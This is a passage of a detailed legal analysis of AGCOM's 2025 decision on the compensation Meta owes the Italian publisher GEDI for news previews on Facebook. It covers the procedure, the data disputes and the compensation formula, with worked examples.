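In its published reasoning on this point, AGCOM did not compare any preview with the article it came from. A sample of GEDI's previews, with views and clicks for each, would have tested more directly whether people read previews instead of articles. Some doubt would remain, since people also skip stories that do not interest them.

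AGCOM could hardly have examined every post from 2022, so it had to generalise to some extent. It could have presumed that previews in the standard format replace the article and let Meta rebut this with examples. Instead, it used a test for single extracts to reach a finding about a whole format. A publisher preparing a claim would be safer with a sample of its own previews, sorted by how much of the story each one reveals. A platform that wants to resist the claim needs to do the same.

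### Why AGCOM left Instagram out

GEDI's claim also covered Instagram, arguing that social networks fall under Article 15 however they display news. Meta answered that Instagram does not generate link previews. Since October 2021, users have been able to put links in Stories, Instagram's temporary posts, but the links appear as plain text and count as bare links.

AGCOM found that news on Instagram comes almost entirely from publishers' own pages, as posts and reels, which are short videos. It excluded reels because a press publication must consist mainly of writing. Ordinary posts could qualify in principle, but in GEDI's posts the picture or video was the main element and the text only commented on it. AGCOM said it could not determine, for the time being, how many posts met the definition, so it excluded Instagram entirely, although it accepted that Instagram profits from news, which on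 average attracts more engagement there than on Facebook.

AGCOM's treatment of reels rests on a questionable reading of the law. The law requires a press publication to be a collection of mainly written work, but allows it to include video. A newspaper's website is still a press publication if it contains clips, and a clip that Instagram copied from it would be part of that publication. AGCOM's result is easier to defend for reels that a publisher makes specially for Instagram, since these may never have been part of the newspaper.

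AGCOM was also stricter about proof for Instagram than for Facebook. It excluded all Instagram posts partly because it did not know how many qualified, yet it included Facebook previews as a whole without counting how many were very short extracts. The Instagram exclusion therefore seems to reflect a lack of evidence in this particular case. Another publisher could try again with an inventory of text-heavy posts, although it would still have to explain why Meta should pay for something the publisher had posted itself.

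### Whether Facebook or its users are using the news

Meta owes nothing for even a long extract if someone else is the one using it. Meta argued that an upload is the user's act, not Facebook's. It ruled out Instagram, publishers' own posts and very short extracts, and accepted that a licence could be needed only for previews of links posted by people other than the publisher. It said these made up about 10% of the news links on Facebook.

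Facebook's ranking system is the main obstacle to this argument, because it determines which posts people see. Meta relied on *YouTube and Cyando*, a 2021 judgment about whether a video platform and a file-hosting service were themselves communicating works that their users had uploaded unlawfully. According to Meta's summary of the judgment, a platform that automatically indexes uploads, offers a search function and recommends items to suit each user's profile does not have concrete knowledge of the content. Meta argued that, without that knowledge, its ranking could not be an intentional communication to the public. Meta also said that it does not proactively organise what users post, and that users alone decide how widely their posts spread.

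AGCOM had good evidence against the last claim. According to Meta's published descriptions, its models predict which posts a person will find relevant, using signals such as the average time spent on each post and the number of interactions it has received. Facebook's terms of use describe a similar analysis of users' behaviour to personalise what they see. Users can adjust their feeds, but neither they nor publishers can inspect or change the underlying models, which are Meta's trade secrets. Because Meta designs and updates the system, AGCOM held that it was responsible for the results even though software produces them. In AGCOM's view, Facebook "uses, or rather reuses" news and earns advertising revenue from doing so.

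GEDI had added that Meta mentions news when it describes the feed, and that advertisers could select "journalism" as an interest when targeting ads.

All this establishes that Meta controls how Facebook distributes news. Meta's legal argument concerned knowledge of particular items, a separate issue, and AGCOM did not answer it directly. AGCOM cited *YouTube and Cyando* only for the general rule that several interdependent criteria must be weighed together to decide whether there is a communication to the public.

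The preamble's remarks on news aggregators, which AGCOM quoted for another purpose, provided a better answer to the argument that automatic selection rules out intention. Aggregators also select articles automatically, so on that argument many of them would fall outside a right that the legislature designed with them in mind. Meta could reply that an aggregator collects articles itself, whereas Facebook receives them from its users. That is a real difference, but it concerns how the articles arrive, not what Facebook does with them afterwards.

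AGCOM also relied on a 2016 communication in which the European Commission worried about how platforms share revenue from works that users upload. The communication is weaker support because it concerned copyright works in general, and the 2019 directive deals with large upload platforms in a separate provision, Article 17.

Szpunar reached the same conclusion as AGCOM with a shorter argument. He separated the user's act from what Facebook does next. Someone who shares an article with a restricted circle, or publicly but without any link to a profit-making activity, falls within the exemption for private or non-commercial use. Facebook then suggests the article to people who neither searched for it nor had it suggested to them by another user. He considered this second use Meta's own and called Facebook a genuine, autonomous provider of content, unusual in that it neither creates nor buys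 what it offers.

Szpunar's distinction clarifies a confusing passage in the determination. AGCOM first explained that only Meta's use counts, not the individual user's conduct. A few pages later, it listed private and non-commercial use by individuals among the reasons why a user's post might not earn compensation. If that exemption also covered Meta's ranking of the post, almost nothing that ordinary people share would qualify for compensation. On Szpunar's approach, the exemption protects the person who shares the article but does not prevent a claim over Meta's later use.

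Wolters Kluwer found Szpunar's reasoning convincing and thought it should be read together with Article 17. His reasoning is more persuasive than Meta's account of Facebook as mere infrastructure, but it fits some posts better than others. When a user shares an article and Facebook simply shows it to that user's friends, the suggestion comes from the user, so Szpunar's description doesn't quite apply. A count of Meta's own uses would need to separate such posts from those that Facebook recommends on its own initiative.

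### Publishers' own posts

Meta gave three reasons for leaving out first-party content, which publishers post on Facebook themselves. First, publishers keep full control of these posts and are the ones using them. Second, the posts address the same readers as the publisher's website, so they do not reach a new public. Third, publishers have already given Meta a licence by accepting Facebook's terms and conditions.

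AGCOM first agreed that such posts earn the publisher nothing, since the publisher freely chooses to make them. Its 2023 resolution and the explanatory report on the Italian decree both support that exclusion. AGCOM then held that Meta reuses a GEDI post when its recommendation system places the post in users' feeds, and that the post should to that extent count as third-party content.

This step leaves little of the exclusion. A post would stay outside the scheme when someone reads it on GEDI's Facebook page, but not when it appears in a feed, where Facebook users mostly see news. AGCOM did not distinguish people who follow the page from people who do not, even though it had defined first-party content as what publishers post for their own readers, and followers fit that description well. Distinguishing the two groups would have kept the exclusion meaningful while treating only unsolicited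 recommendations as Meta's reuse.

The reclassification can probably meet the EU court's condition that the provider itself must use the content. If ranking a post counts as use by Meta, it counts whether a reader or a newspaper uploaded the post. The label "third-party" adds nothing to that argument and obscures who published the post.

Consent is the harder problem. Szpunar thought that publishers who share their own articles on a social network cannot claim payment under Article 15, even for the network's later uses, as long as those uses comply with its terms of service. He reasoned that, because the right is exclusive, a publisher who posts an article should be presumed to have permitted those uses. The EU court did not rule on the point, but publishers may license their work for free, and posting under Facebook's terms looks very much like a free licence.

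AGCOM had anticipated the argument and objected that Meta alone writes the terms and that they cannot override Article 15. It said the article would cease to apply to social networks if accepting the terms meant giving up compensation.

The second objection is overstated, because the scheme would still cover previews that other people post, although Meta puts these at only a tenth of news links. The first is stronger, given how much publishers depend on platforms. Szpunar also supported his presumption with *Soulier and Doke*, a 2016 judgment on out-of-print books, in which the Court accepted implied consent only under strict conditions, including that authors actually know about the future use. Publishers know that Facebook distributes posts through the feed, and reaching people there is a large part of why they post, though a publisher could say that it never learned how Facebook's models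 would use its posts.

AGCOM's account of the audience also has a gap. AGCOM explained that the right of communication to the public covers a work already available to the public only if the work reaches people by a new technical means, or reaches a public that the rightholder did not have in mind when first authorising publication. It showed that Facebook's audience is large, but did not identify a new public that GEDI had not considered when it posted there. AGCOM might have done better to rely on the right to forbid copying, which does not require a new public, although the publisher's consent would still be a defence.

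Putting publishers' own posts back among the uses that need a licence is therefore the weakest part of the classification. It would be easier to defend if a publisher had expressly reserved its rights over redistribution, or could show that Facebook went beyond its own terms. Without something like this, a platform has a good argument that the publisher has already permitted the use for free.

National courts will probably have to decide both disputes. Saltarelli (2026), in *Press publishers' rights and digital platforms*, a note for the law firm Jacobacci, described whether platforms directly use articles that their users upload or share as a potentially significant open issue. Rosati expects litigation on this issue and sees an obvious parallel in the older dispute over whether upload platforms are themselves liable for infringing works, which the Court addressed in *YouTube and Cyando*.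 The parallel is more favourable to Meta than Szpunar's opinion is.

If those courts follow Szpunar on both disputes, Meta will need licences for articles that Facebook recommends from other people's posts, but not for the publishers' own posts, which account for most of the news people see there.

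## Negotiating: deadlines, data and visibility

A publisher that wants payment for these uses must first ask the platform to negotiate. The request starts a timetable set out in AGCOM's regulation, *Allegato A alla delibera n. 3/23/CONS* (2023). Under that timetable, the process should take at most about six months from the request to AGCOM's payment figure, but it took GEDI and Meta just over two years.

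| Step | Time limit | GEDI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher or platform asks for talks | None | 6 June 2023 |
| The two sides try to agree | 30 days | No agreement |
| Either side applies to AGCOM | The next 60 days | 4 September 2023 |
| AGCOM notifies both sides | 5 working days | 11 September 2023 |
| The other side files its data and price proposal | 10 working days from the notice | Proposal filed 6 October 2023 |
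| AGCOM calls a meeting | Call within 5 working days, meeting within 10 days of the call | 29 October 2024 |
| Both sides may add to their proposals | 5 days after the meeting | Extended to 15 November 2024 |
| AGCOM decides | 60 working days from the application | 10 July 2025 |

AGCOM treats a late application as inadmissible. GEDI applied on the ninetieth and last day, counting from 6 June. Its first price proposal had reached Meta only a week earlier, on 28 August, because the two companies had spent much of the summer arguing about which of GEDI's websites qualified.

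Meta complained that this left no time for a real negotiation, and asked AGCOM to close the case or pause it for 90 days. Meta was right that the time was short, but the deadline gave GEDI little choice. After another fortnight of talks, GEDI would have lost the right to apply based on its June request, and the regulation doesn't specify whether a publisher can send a new one. GEDI had warned Meta that it would apply and had offered to keep talking, with the procedure on hold if necessary.

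AGCOM added the 60-day window for applying, which is not in the statute. It said the window was meant to allow for complex negotiations while keeping the process certain and effective. The statute gives AGCOM 60 days to decide, but the regulation changes this to 60 working days, or about 12 weeks.

### Why sixty working days became twenty-two months

For GEDI those twelve weeks would have ended in late November 2023. By then AGCOM had stopped the count while its notice went to Ireland by registered post, while Meta read GEDI's documents and while GEDI gathered figures that AGCOM had requested. In mid-November both companies asked for a pause until 31 January 2024 to continue negotiating. The Lazio court's suspension of the regulation then kept the case on hold until the Council of State lifted the suspension in March.

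Meta asked AGCOM to wait for the EU court's ruling as well. AGCOM refused, and on 30 April 2024 Meta sued over that refusal, the restart of the procedure and a request for data. AGCOM paused the procedure again while the courts considered Meta's requests for interim relief, and gave Meta more time to answer.

The regulation expressly provides for only one pause, of up to twenty days, for further enquiries around the meeting. AGCOM went far beyond that, though often because a party had asked or a court had intervened. Litigation doesn't account for all of the delay. The last exchange with the parties listed in AGCOM's decision dates from 4 December 2024, seven months before it decided. In July 2024, almost a year before that decision, AGCOM (2024) announced a figure for GEDI's parallel claim against Microsoft over the search engine Bing.

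The official meeting with Meta produced no agreement. If it had, the signed minutes would have bound both sides as a contract and ended the procedure. Both sides were willing to meet again without AGCOM, so AGCOM extended the time for new proposals, but that attempt failed too. AGCOM blamed the distance between their positions rather than its own involvement. That is plausible, since they disagreed about whether Instagram and publishers' own posts counted at all.

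### What each side files

The applicant fills in all of AGCOM's online form and attaches a price proposal and any useful documents. Each platform needs a separate application. If a representative signs, the applicant must attach a notarised or authenticated power of attorney. AGCOM won't take a case while the same parties are in court over the same rights, and it closes the file if the applicant goes to court later. If AGCOM's staff close a case, the applicant has ten working days to object to AGCOM's board.

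The other party must send AGCOM and the applicant the data needed to calculate the compensation and its own price proposal. If it misses the meeting or proposes nothing, AGCOM can decide on the applicant's proposal or set an amount itself. This gives some practical effect to the "obligation to enter into negotiations" in the Court of Justice's answer. The AGCOM regulation sets no fine for refusing to negotiate, but a platform that refuses risks compensation based on the publisher's proposal.

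Meta contested the application by GEDI Gruppo Editoriale on two formal grounds. The first was that GEDI was a holding company that published nothing itself and had attached no special power of attorney. AGCOM accepted the application because GEDI's legal representative had signed it, GEDI controlled the subsidiaries that published the titles, and the procedure was voluntary and its result was not binding. GEDI later supplied authorisations from its subsidiaries. A publishing group can avoid this argument by attaching these to its application.

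Meta's second objection was that GEDI had enclosed two different lists of domains without saying which one its price covered. AGCOM replied that a proposal may rest on purely commercial reasoning and may change during the procedure, and that its scope has to be clear only when AGCOM judges it. This flexibility suits a negotiation, but it was awkward for Meta. In October 2024, more than a year into the case, Meta was still asking to see GEDI's offer and learn what the licence would cover before the meeting took place. AGCOM then reopened the question of access to documents so that each side could see the essentials of the other's case.

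Both sides had also made their first proposals without AGCOM's detailed guidance on how it would test them. Being able to revise the proposals after the meeting reduced this problem. AGCOM published the guidance, a methodological note, on 30 July 2024, and Meta challenged it in court in November.

### Visibility during the talks

One sentence of the regulation bans providers from limiting publishers' visibility in search results. Canella Camaiora describe the ban as binding both sides and covering only unjustified restrictions, but the text addresses only providers and does not mention whether a restriction is justified. They are right that the ban gives a publisher no general or permanent right to distribution by Facebook.

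The words "search results" fit Google or Bing much better than a social network. They would cover Facebook's search function, but most people see news on Facebook in the feed, which the rule doesn't mention. If Facebook ranked GEDI's articles lower in the feed during the talks, GEDI could argue that this put the same pressure on it as hiding them from search results. Meta could make what seems the stronger argument, that the Court of Justice of the European Union also referred only to search results and that a limit on Meta's freedom to conduct a business needs a basis in law.

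It is also unclear how long the ban lasts. The regulation places it in the chapter on AGCOM's procedure, and AGCOM stresses that an application doesn't interrupt negotiations, so the ban probably continues as long as the parties are negotiating. If so, it would have covered GEDI from June 2023 until at least November 2024. Once talks have ended for good, the ban no longer prevents a platform from dropping the publisher's articles.

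A change that lowers all news in a search engine's results is harder to classify. Taken literally, the ban covers such a change, because the ban doesn't require intent to punish a particular publisher. A court applying the proportionality condition might still hesitate to let one publisher's request for talks freeze a search engine's ranking system for months.

AGCOM oversees the regulation as a whole, but the regulation's fine applies only to failure to provide information. A publisher that suspects a breach would need its own evidence, and the most useful would be a record of its search visibility from before it asked for talks. AGCOM's published decision mentions no complaint from GEDI on this point.

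### The duty to hand over data

The duty to disclose data, unlike the visibility rule, is enforceable by a fine. The duty covers any data needed to apply AGCOM's criteria for compensation, and a collecting society can request it on a publisher's behalf. The criteria start from the advertising revenue the platform earns from the publisher's articles and add one factor that the statute doesn't list: whether each side follows recognised codes of conduct.

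AGCOM may at any time request any other information it needs to set the payment, including the main parameters of how the service works, and it may carry out inspections. AGCOM estimated Meta's online advertising revenue in Italy at about €1.47 billion for 2022. On that figure, the maximum fine, 1% of Italian turnover, would be about €15 million. The equivalent article for media monitoring and press review firms omits the words "on the national market", so an international firm's fine could be based on more than its Italian turnover.

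A platform has thirty days to supply the data, just as long as the two sides have to reach an agreement. It can therefore comply in full and still leave the publisher without figures until the first period of talks ends. Any informed bargaining then has to happen in the next sixty days, while the publisher is also preparing its application. GEDI sensibly sent its data request together with its request to negotiate. Meta supplied some of the information on 14 July 2023, about a week after the thirty-day deadline, and GEDI asked for more in August. Meta's thirty days to answer that second request would have run past GEDI's deadline for applying to AGCOM.

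### Keeping the figures confidential

Meta had sent that first information the day after the two companies signed a non-disclosure agreement. The regulation already bound publishers to confidentiality, but once the case reached AGCOM, Meta asked the regulator to sign a confidentiality agreement, to order GEDI to sign one, to restrict use of the data to the procedure, and to watch for breaches.

AGCOM refused to order anything, saying that such an agreement is a private matter between the parties. It said that its own rules on access to documents and its staff's code of ethics protected the material, which only the official in charge and the responsible director held. It also suggested extending the 2023 agreement to cover the new procedure, but the parties did not do so. When each side later asked to see the other's documents, GEDI would consent only if it could see everything Meta had filed,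 and Meta would consent only under a new confidentiality agreement. The dispute over access ran from late August to mid-October 2024.

Meta's concern was reasonable because the regulation has no fine for a publisher that leaks or misuses a platform's figures. AGCOM told Meta that the duty of confidentiality bound both parties, but the articles AGCOM relied on mention only publishers. GEDI also had sensitive figures at stake, such as its redirect revenue and its spending on technology. A confidentiality agreement covering both the talks and the procedure, with a remedy for breach, would have protected both companies and removed one of Meta's reasons for withholding documents.

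### Two requests for Meta's figures

AGCOM sent Meta its first formal request for data on 17 April 2024. The Lazio court declined to suspend the request in May, but the Council of State suspended it on 21 June and let the rest of the procedure continue. AGCOM sent a narrower request on 2 July. On 24 October the Lazio court annulled the April request, finding that it went beyond the purpose of the procedure and was not strictly relevant to the criteria.

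| Subject | April 2024 request | July 2024 request |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Total and advertising revenue from Italian users for each Meta service, plus advertising revenue from the Facebook and Instagram feeds, for 2021 and 2022 | Advertising revenue connected with GEDI's publications in 2022 |
| Type of content | Share of editorial content on Facebook and Instagram, with separate shares for publishers' and users' posts | No request |
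| Audience | Views and interactions for GEDI and the main Italian publishers | GEDI's share of all Italian publishers' views and interactions, plus the other publishers' shares, anonymised if necessary |
| Investment | Spending on technology for distributing news | Much the same |
| Other deals | Details of contracts with Italian and European publishers | No request |

Both requests also covered codes of conduct and the method behind Meta's price proposal. Meta replied to the July request on 13 August 2024 but sued over it in November, and that case was still pending when AGCOM made the GEDI determination.

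The narrower request left AGCOM without the most useful figure, the advertising revenue from Facebook's feed in Italy. Meta had based its own price proposal on that figure, and AGCOM had asked for it in April. In July, AGCOM followed the wording of its first criterion literally and asked instead for the revenue from GEDI's publications, which Meta said it could not determine. Without either figure, AGCOM couldn't retrace Meta's calculation and did not accept that the proposal met the criteria. It also rejected GEDI's proposal, partly because GEDI had relied on rough estimates from public sources.

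Meta's answer was not unreasonable in itself, because companies don't normally record advertising revenue article by article. AGCOM had foreseen this difficulty when it adopted the regulation in 2023, and explained in its resolution that a platform unable to match revenue to one publisher's articles should use another method, such as estimating the total revenue from all eligible news and dividing it among publishers according to use. On AGCOM's reading, the duty can require a platform to produce an estimate as well as hand over existing records.

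Meta also refused to supply other publishers' audience figures, even anonymised, because those publishers were not parties to the case. AGCOM wanted the figures to rank GEDI against its competitors. It eventually relied on data from the audience measurement firm Comscore.

GEDI was slow as well. On 30 October 2023, AGCOM asked it for data on its redirect revenue and a sample of its articles within about two weeks. The case was then on hold for much of the time, but AGCOM still had to send a reminder in July 2024, and GEDI replied on the same day as Meta. Redirect revenue reduces what the platform owes, so AGCOM could not finish the calculation without the data.

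### Drafting a request that survives a challenge

The April request had obvious weaknesses. It covered 2021, although GEDI's application contained a price only for 2022. It included total revenue, although the criteria concern advertising revenue, and contracts with other publishers, which might show a market price but aren't part of the criteria. By AGCOM's account of the judgment, the court objected to the request as a whole, so it may have had little objection to the feed figure. AGCOM seems to have overcorrected in July by leaving that figure out.

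A better request would have given the reason for each item. AGCOM has to decide whether each side's proposal meets the criteria, and its 2023 resolution requires a party to provide everything needed to verify its method step by step. AGCOM could therefore have asked for Facebook's 2022 feed advertising revenue in Italy, which Meta used in its own proposal, and for the steps from that figure to the sum offered. Meta might still have objected, but it would have had to explain why AGCOM should assess the calculation without its starting figure.

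The same request should have asked for an estimate of the revenue from all eligible news on Facebook, and a measure for dividing it, in case Meta could not isolate the revenue from GEDI's articles. For the audience criterion, AGCOM needed only to know GEDI's size class, so it could have asked Meta for the boundaries between classes and GEDI's position, without requesting a figure for each of GEDI's competitors.

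Publishers writing to a platform directly face the same limit, because the regulation entitles them only to data needed to apply the criteria. Before sending the request, they should decide which titles, service and year it covers, since all three changed or remained in dispute during GEDI's case. Canella Camaiora advise them to document which content the platform used, in what form, for how long and its potential economic value. That record also helps with the EU court's condition on use. Publishers should ask for everything they need in the first request, because the answer to a second one would arrive so late.

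Careful drafting helps only if a platform has something to lose by withholding data. AGCOM's published decision records no fine on Meta and no inspection. AGCOM replaced the missing numbers with its own estimates, several of which it described as cautious, so Meta may have received a lower figure than full disclosure would have produced. With a valid request, AGCOM could fine a platform that withholds the data. It can also inspect a platform's records without waiting for an answer.

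## Calculating the compensation

Each side's figures, and the estimates that AGCOM used in their place, feed into a formula in Article 4 of the AGCOM regulation. Under AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di individuazione dei criteri di riferimento* (2023), the calculation starts from the advertising revenue that a platform earns by using a publisher's articles. AGCOM subtracts the publisher's redirect revenue and multiplies the remainder by a rate of up to 70%:

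compensation = (RP − RR) × a

In the formula, RP is the platform's advertising revenue from the publisher's articles, RR is the revenue the publisher earns from traffic the platform redirects to its site, and a is the rate. The formula is still in force because the Lazio court dismissed Meta's challenge to the regulation.

The subtraction estimates the difference between what the platform gains from the articles and what the publisher gains from having them on the platform. AGCOM's *Nota metodologica per la determinazione dell'equo compenso ex art. 43-bis LDA*, the guidance it published in July 2024, calls this difference the "value gap". If a platform earns €100 from a publisher's articles and the publisher earns €20 from the readers the platform sends it, the gap is €80. A rate of 50% transfers €40 to the publisher and leaves each side with €60, while a rate of 70% leaves the publisher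 with €76 and the platform with €44.

AGCOM can therefore set a publisher's share at well over half of the advertising gains. It chose the 70% cap after looking at comparable licensing agreements in Italy and abroad and weighing several interests, including the two sides' unequal bargaining power, the economic sustainability of the payment and the public interest in a pluralist press. The cap is a policy judgment and was not derived from either side's costs, though a publisher could defend a share above half on the ground that it pays for the journalism. AGCOM has reserved the right to adjust the cap as market practice develops.

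The formula counts only direct gains. GEDI wanted to add the value of the data that Facebook collects when people interact with news, which it thought experts could estimate. AGCOM agreed that such benefits exist but left them out because measuring them would be expensive and would invite more litigation. The omission is large, since AGCOM itself considers it reasonable to say that a good part of what social networks gain from news comes from data and network effects. The formula also leaves out some of the publisher's gains, because redirect revenue covers only advertising on the publisher's site, not subscriptions sold to readers who arrived from Facebook.

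Media monitoring and press review firms instead pay a percentage of their whole turnover from those services, with nothing deducted for benefits to publishers. AGCOM treats 8% as the minimum rate, a figure taken from Promopress, a collective licensing system that FIEG set up in 2012. The 70% cap for platforms is much higher, but it applies to a much narrower sum.

### How GEDI's rate reached 62%

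Seven criteria determine the rate. The regulation ranks them by importance, and AGCOM's guidance gives each a range of percentage points. The rate is the only part of the GEDI calculation that AGCOM published in full.

| Criterion, in the regulation's order | Points available | GEDI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the publisher's articles on the platform, and interactions with them | 0 to 20 | 20 |
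| The publisher's online audience | 13 to 17 | 17 |
| Number of journalists | 10 to 14 | 14 |
| The publisher's investment in technology | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| The platform's investment in technology for news | −7 to 0 | 0 |
| Codes of conduct | Up to 6 for the publisher, less a discount for the platform | 3 |
| The publisher's age | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Rate | At most 70 | 62 |

GEDI scored the maximum on most of the criteria that applied to it. Comscore's count of unique users placed *La Repubblica*'s Facebook page in the top class. GEDI's titles averaged 26.4 million unique users online in 2022, above the 15 million needed for the top band, and the group had more than 100 journalists. For age, AGCOM looked at the group's oldest title, the *Gazzetta di Mantova*, founded in 1664, which GEDI sold in the autumn of 2023. Without it, the oldest title would have been *La Stampa*, founded in 1867, and GEDI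 would have scored half a point less.

AGCOM redacted the growth in GEDI's technology investment, but GEDI's score of five points means it must have been between 1% and 20% a year. The regulation refers to the costs a publisher has borne, but under the guidance, the score depends on how fast those costs grew. A publisher that invests a large but constant amount every year therefore gets no points, while one that doubles a tiny budget gets ten.

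Meta told AGCOM that it had not invested in technology to help distribute news. That answer fitted its argument that news matters little to Facebook, but it meant giving up a discount of up to seven points.

GEDI received all six points for codes of conduct, and Meta received a discount of three points. AGCOM found that both companies met all its tests. Meta had signed the EU's codes on disinformation and works with certified fact-checkers. The guidance allows up to 1.5 points in either direction on each of four tests, which suggests that Meta could have received a discount of six points. AGCOM treated three as the maximum without explaining why. A six-point discount would have made the rate 59%.

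Scores for audience and staffing vary less than their maximums suggest. A publisher with almost no online audience still gets 13 points for audience, and one with five or fewer journalists gets 10 for staff. Size matters much more in the other half of the formula, which multiplies the revenue by the publisher's share of news on the platform.

### From Meta's Italian revenue to GEDI's articles

A search engine sells advertising against keywords, so it can in principle link an article in its results to the advertising revenue from that results page. Facebook sells access to particular kinds of people and places the advertisements between whatever posts each person sees, so advertisers don't buy space next to a particular *La Repubblica* article. AGCOM therefore expected social networks to work down from their total advertising revenue, and it used this method itself for Meta.

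AGCOM started from €1,471,360,000, Meta's online advertising revenue in Italy in 2022. It took this figure from its annual valuation of the Italian media and communications market, of which Meta had 7.6%. Almost all of that revenue came from Facebook and Instagram, so AGCOM divided it between them according to the time Italians spent on each.

Dividing advertising revenue by time assumes that a minute on Facebook earns as much as a minute on Instagram. AGCOM called the result cautious because time is not the only thing that affects advertising revenue. This doesn't follow, since the other factors could make the true figure higher or lower. If advertisers paid more for a minute on Instagram, the method would credit Facebook with too much revenue.

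AGCOM then estimated how much of people's time on Facebook goes to news:

t_IF = (n_F × t_I) ÷ t_F

- t_IF is the share of time on Facebook that goes to news;
- n_F is the share of people who get news on Facebook, out of everyone in Italy who gets news online;
- t_I is the average time people spend on news online;
- t_F is the average time users spend on Facebook.

AGCOM redacted its result, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 30% of people who get news online use Facebook for it, people spend 10 minutes a day on online news, and Facebook users spend 30 minutes a day on Facebook. News then takes up 0.30 × 10 ÷ 30, or 10%, of the time on Facebook.

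The weak point of the formula is n_F. Someone who reads news for two minutes on Facebook and eight minutes on newspapers' own sites counts as a Facebook news user, and the formula attributes all ten minutes to Facebook. Since many people use several sources, this probably overstates the share of news. The formula could instead understate the share if t_I, which came from the audience measurement system Audiweb, leaves out news read on social networks. AGCOM did not explain which time t_I covers.

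Still, measuring time is better than a method AGCOM had suggested in its guidance, multiplying revenue by the percentage of users who go to the platform for news. That method would have counted someone who glances at one headline in half an hour as spending the whole half hour on news.

### Narrowing the sum to GEDI's posts

AGCOM then counted only the revenue from content that qualifies for payment. To do this, it used publishers' share of the content posted on Facebook in Italy in 2022. It included publishers' posts because, in its view, Meta reuses them when it places them in people's feeds. It assumed that posts by ordinary users earned nothing because it had no solid data on how many contained previews.

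The sum is therefore based entirely on publishers' own posts, for which Advocate General Szpunar would allow no payment. If a court agreed with him, none of AGCOM's figure would remain. GEDI might still have a claim for previews that other people posted, but AGCOM had valued those at zero. Basing the sum on publishers' own posts also fits poorly with AGCOM's own guidance, under which social networks should deduct the revenue from content that publishers upload themselves. A publisher preparing a claim would do better to estimate the revenue from its own posts and from other people's posts separately, so that a court could reject one estimate without invalidating the other.

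AGCOM also described the percentage as a share of "total content" without specifying whether that means everything on Facebook or only news. Suppose publishers post 2% of everything on Facebook and 60% of the news. AGCOM had already reduced the revenue to the part that comes from news, so the right multiplier would be 60%. Using 2% would remove the non-news content a second time and reduce the payment to one-thirtieth of the correct amount.

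Meta had offered worldwide figures for how views of news divide between publishers' posts and users' posts. AGCOM rejected them partly because it could not check them, which was a reasonable objection. It also wanted to use each group's share of posts instead of views, arguing that the earlier step, based on time, had already captured the economic effect of the content. But that step measured the time spent on all news together, without showing how that time divided between the two kinds of post. Views would have been a better guide to that division than the number of posts.

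The same problem affects the last share, GEDI's portion of all the posts that publishers made on Facebook in Italy. An article that a million people saw counts the same as one that few people saw, and a publisher could raise its share by posting more often. AGCOM's guidance had suggested dividing revenue according to engagement, meaning how much people view and react to posts. GEDI and Meta had supplied numbers of followers, interactions and clicks, but these covered different years and different titles, so AGCOM used Comscore's count of posts instead. AGCOM left out GEDI Visual, whose articles already appear on the group's other sites, and counted the radio stations' posts at one third because about two thirds of their output was purely audio or video.

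AGCOM then subtracted GEDI's redirect revenue from its estimate of Meta's revenue from GEDI's articles. A publisher can calculate its redirect revenue by multiplying its website's advertising revenue by the share of visits that come from the platform. If the platform also sells the publisher's advertising space, the publisher subtracts the platform's commission from the result.

AGCOM tells publishers to exclude, where possible, visits that come from their own posts on social networks. This makes sense if those posts earn no compensation. In the GEDI case, however, all the revenue in the calculation came from such posts, so the visits they generated should have been counted too. Otherwise Meta would pay for the posts without getting credit for the readers they sent to GEDI. In its published reasoning, AGCOM mentions an adjustment for ineligible titles but does not address these visits.

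Finally, AGCOM multiplied the remainder by 62%. As Canella Camaiora point out, this rate is public, but the resulting amount for 2022 is redacted. Most of the shares used to calculate it are redacted too. Meta had asked AGCOM in October 2024 to keep any sum strictly confidential.

### A worked example with invented shares

The example below uses AGCOM's actual rate and its figure for Meta's Italian revenue. The shares and the redirect revenue are invented, so the result is not an estimate of what Meta owes GEDI.

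| Step | Multiplier or deduction | Result in € million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's online advertising revenue in Italy, 2022 | Real figure | 1,471.36 |
| Facebook's share, by time spent | 60% (invented) | 882.82 |
| Share of that time spent on news | 10% (invented) | 88.28 |
| Share of posts from publishers | 20% (invented) | 17.66 |
| GEDI's share of publishers' posts | 15% (invented) | 2.65 |
| Redirect revenue | Minus 0.5 (invented) | 2.15 |
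| Rate | 62% (real) | 1.33 |

If news takes up 3% of the time instead of 10%, Meta's revenue from GEDI's articles falls from €2.65 million to €0.79 million. Subtracting the same €0.5 million leaves €0.29 million, and the payment is about €0.18 million. A 70% fall in the news share thus reduces the payment by 86%.

The payment falls faster because GEDI's redirect revenue stays the same. GEDI knows how many visitors Facebook sends it, and that number doesn't depend on the estimate of Facebook's news revenue. As the platform's revenue gets smaller, the fixed deduction takes away a larger part of it. At a news share of about 1.9%, Meta's revenue from GEDI's articles would equal GEDI's redirect revenue, and the payment would be zero.

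The rate has less effect within the range that AGCOM and GEDI disputed. Raising it from 62% to the 70% that GEDI wanted would add only €0.17 million. Meta wanted a rate below 10%, and a rate of 10% would cut the payment to €0.21 million.

Small publishers can do much worse under the formula than one would expect from their rate. In the same invented market, Meta would earn about €88,000 from the articles of a local paper with 0.5% of publishers' posts and views. The paper's rate would be 48%, not dramatically lower than GEDI's, if it had 30 journalists, a small online audience, no growth in technology spending, a founding date of 1970, and the same three points as GEDI for codes of conduct. But if it earns €60,000 from readers whom Facebook sends to its site, the payment is only about €13,600. If it earns €90,000 from them, it gets nothing. The deduction for this income is likely to matter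 most to local papers, which tend to gain the most from such traffic.

### Why AGCOM rejected both proposals

GEDI's first proposal, in August 2023, was to multiply an estimate of Meta's Italian advertising revenue from news by GEDI's 29% share of the online news market and by the maximum rate of 70%. A year later, it gave AGCOM a more detailed calculation. GEDI started with Meta's worldwide advertising revenue, $113.6 billion in 2022, and used Meta's accounts and the number of Italian users to estimate the part earned in Italy. It attributed 16% of that part to news, multiplied that amount by its market share, subtracted redirect revenue and again applied the 70% rate.

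The 16% came from *Google Benefit from News Content* (2019), a study by the News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association. The study found that 16% of clicks on the results of the most popular Google searches went to news. AGCOM objected that it covered only the United States and concerned a search engine, which works differently from Facebook. This objection is strong because people who type a query are looking for something, whereas Facebook users mostly come across news while looking at other things.

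AGCOM also found the revenue estimate too rough. Meta's accounts don't separate Facebook's revenue from that of its other services, and their figure for Europe includes Russia and Turkey. The number of Italian users is a poor indicator of Italian advertising revenue. GEDI's market share was for online news as a whole, and GEDI had not shown that it held the same share on Facebook. It also had not explained how each criterion contributed to a rate of 70%.

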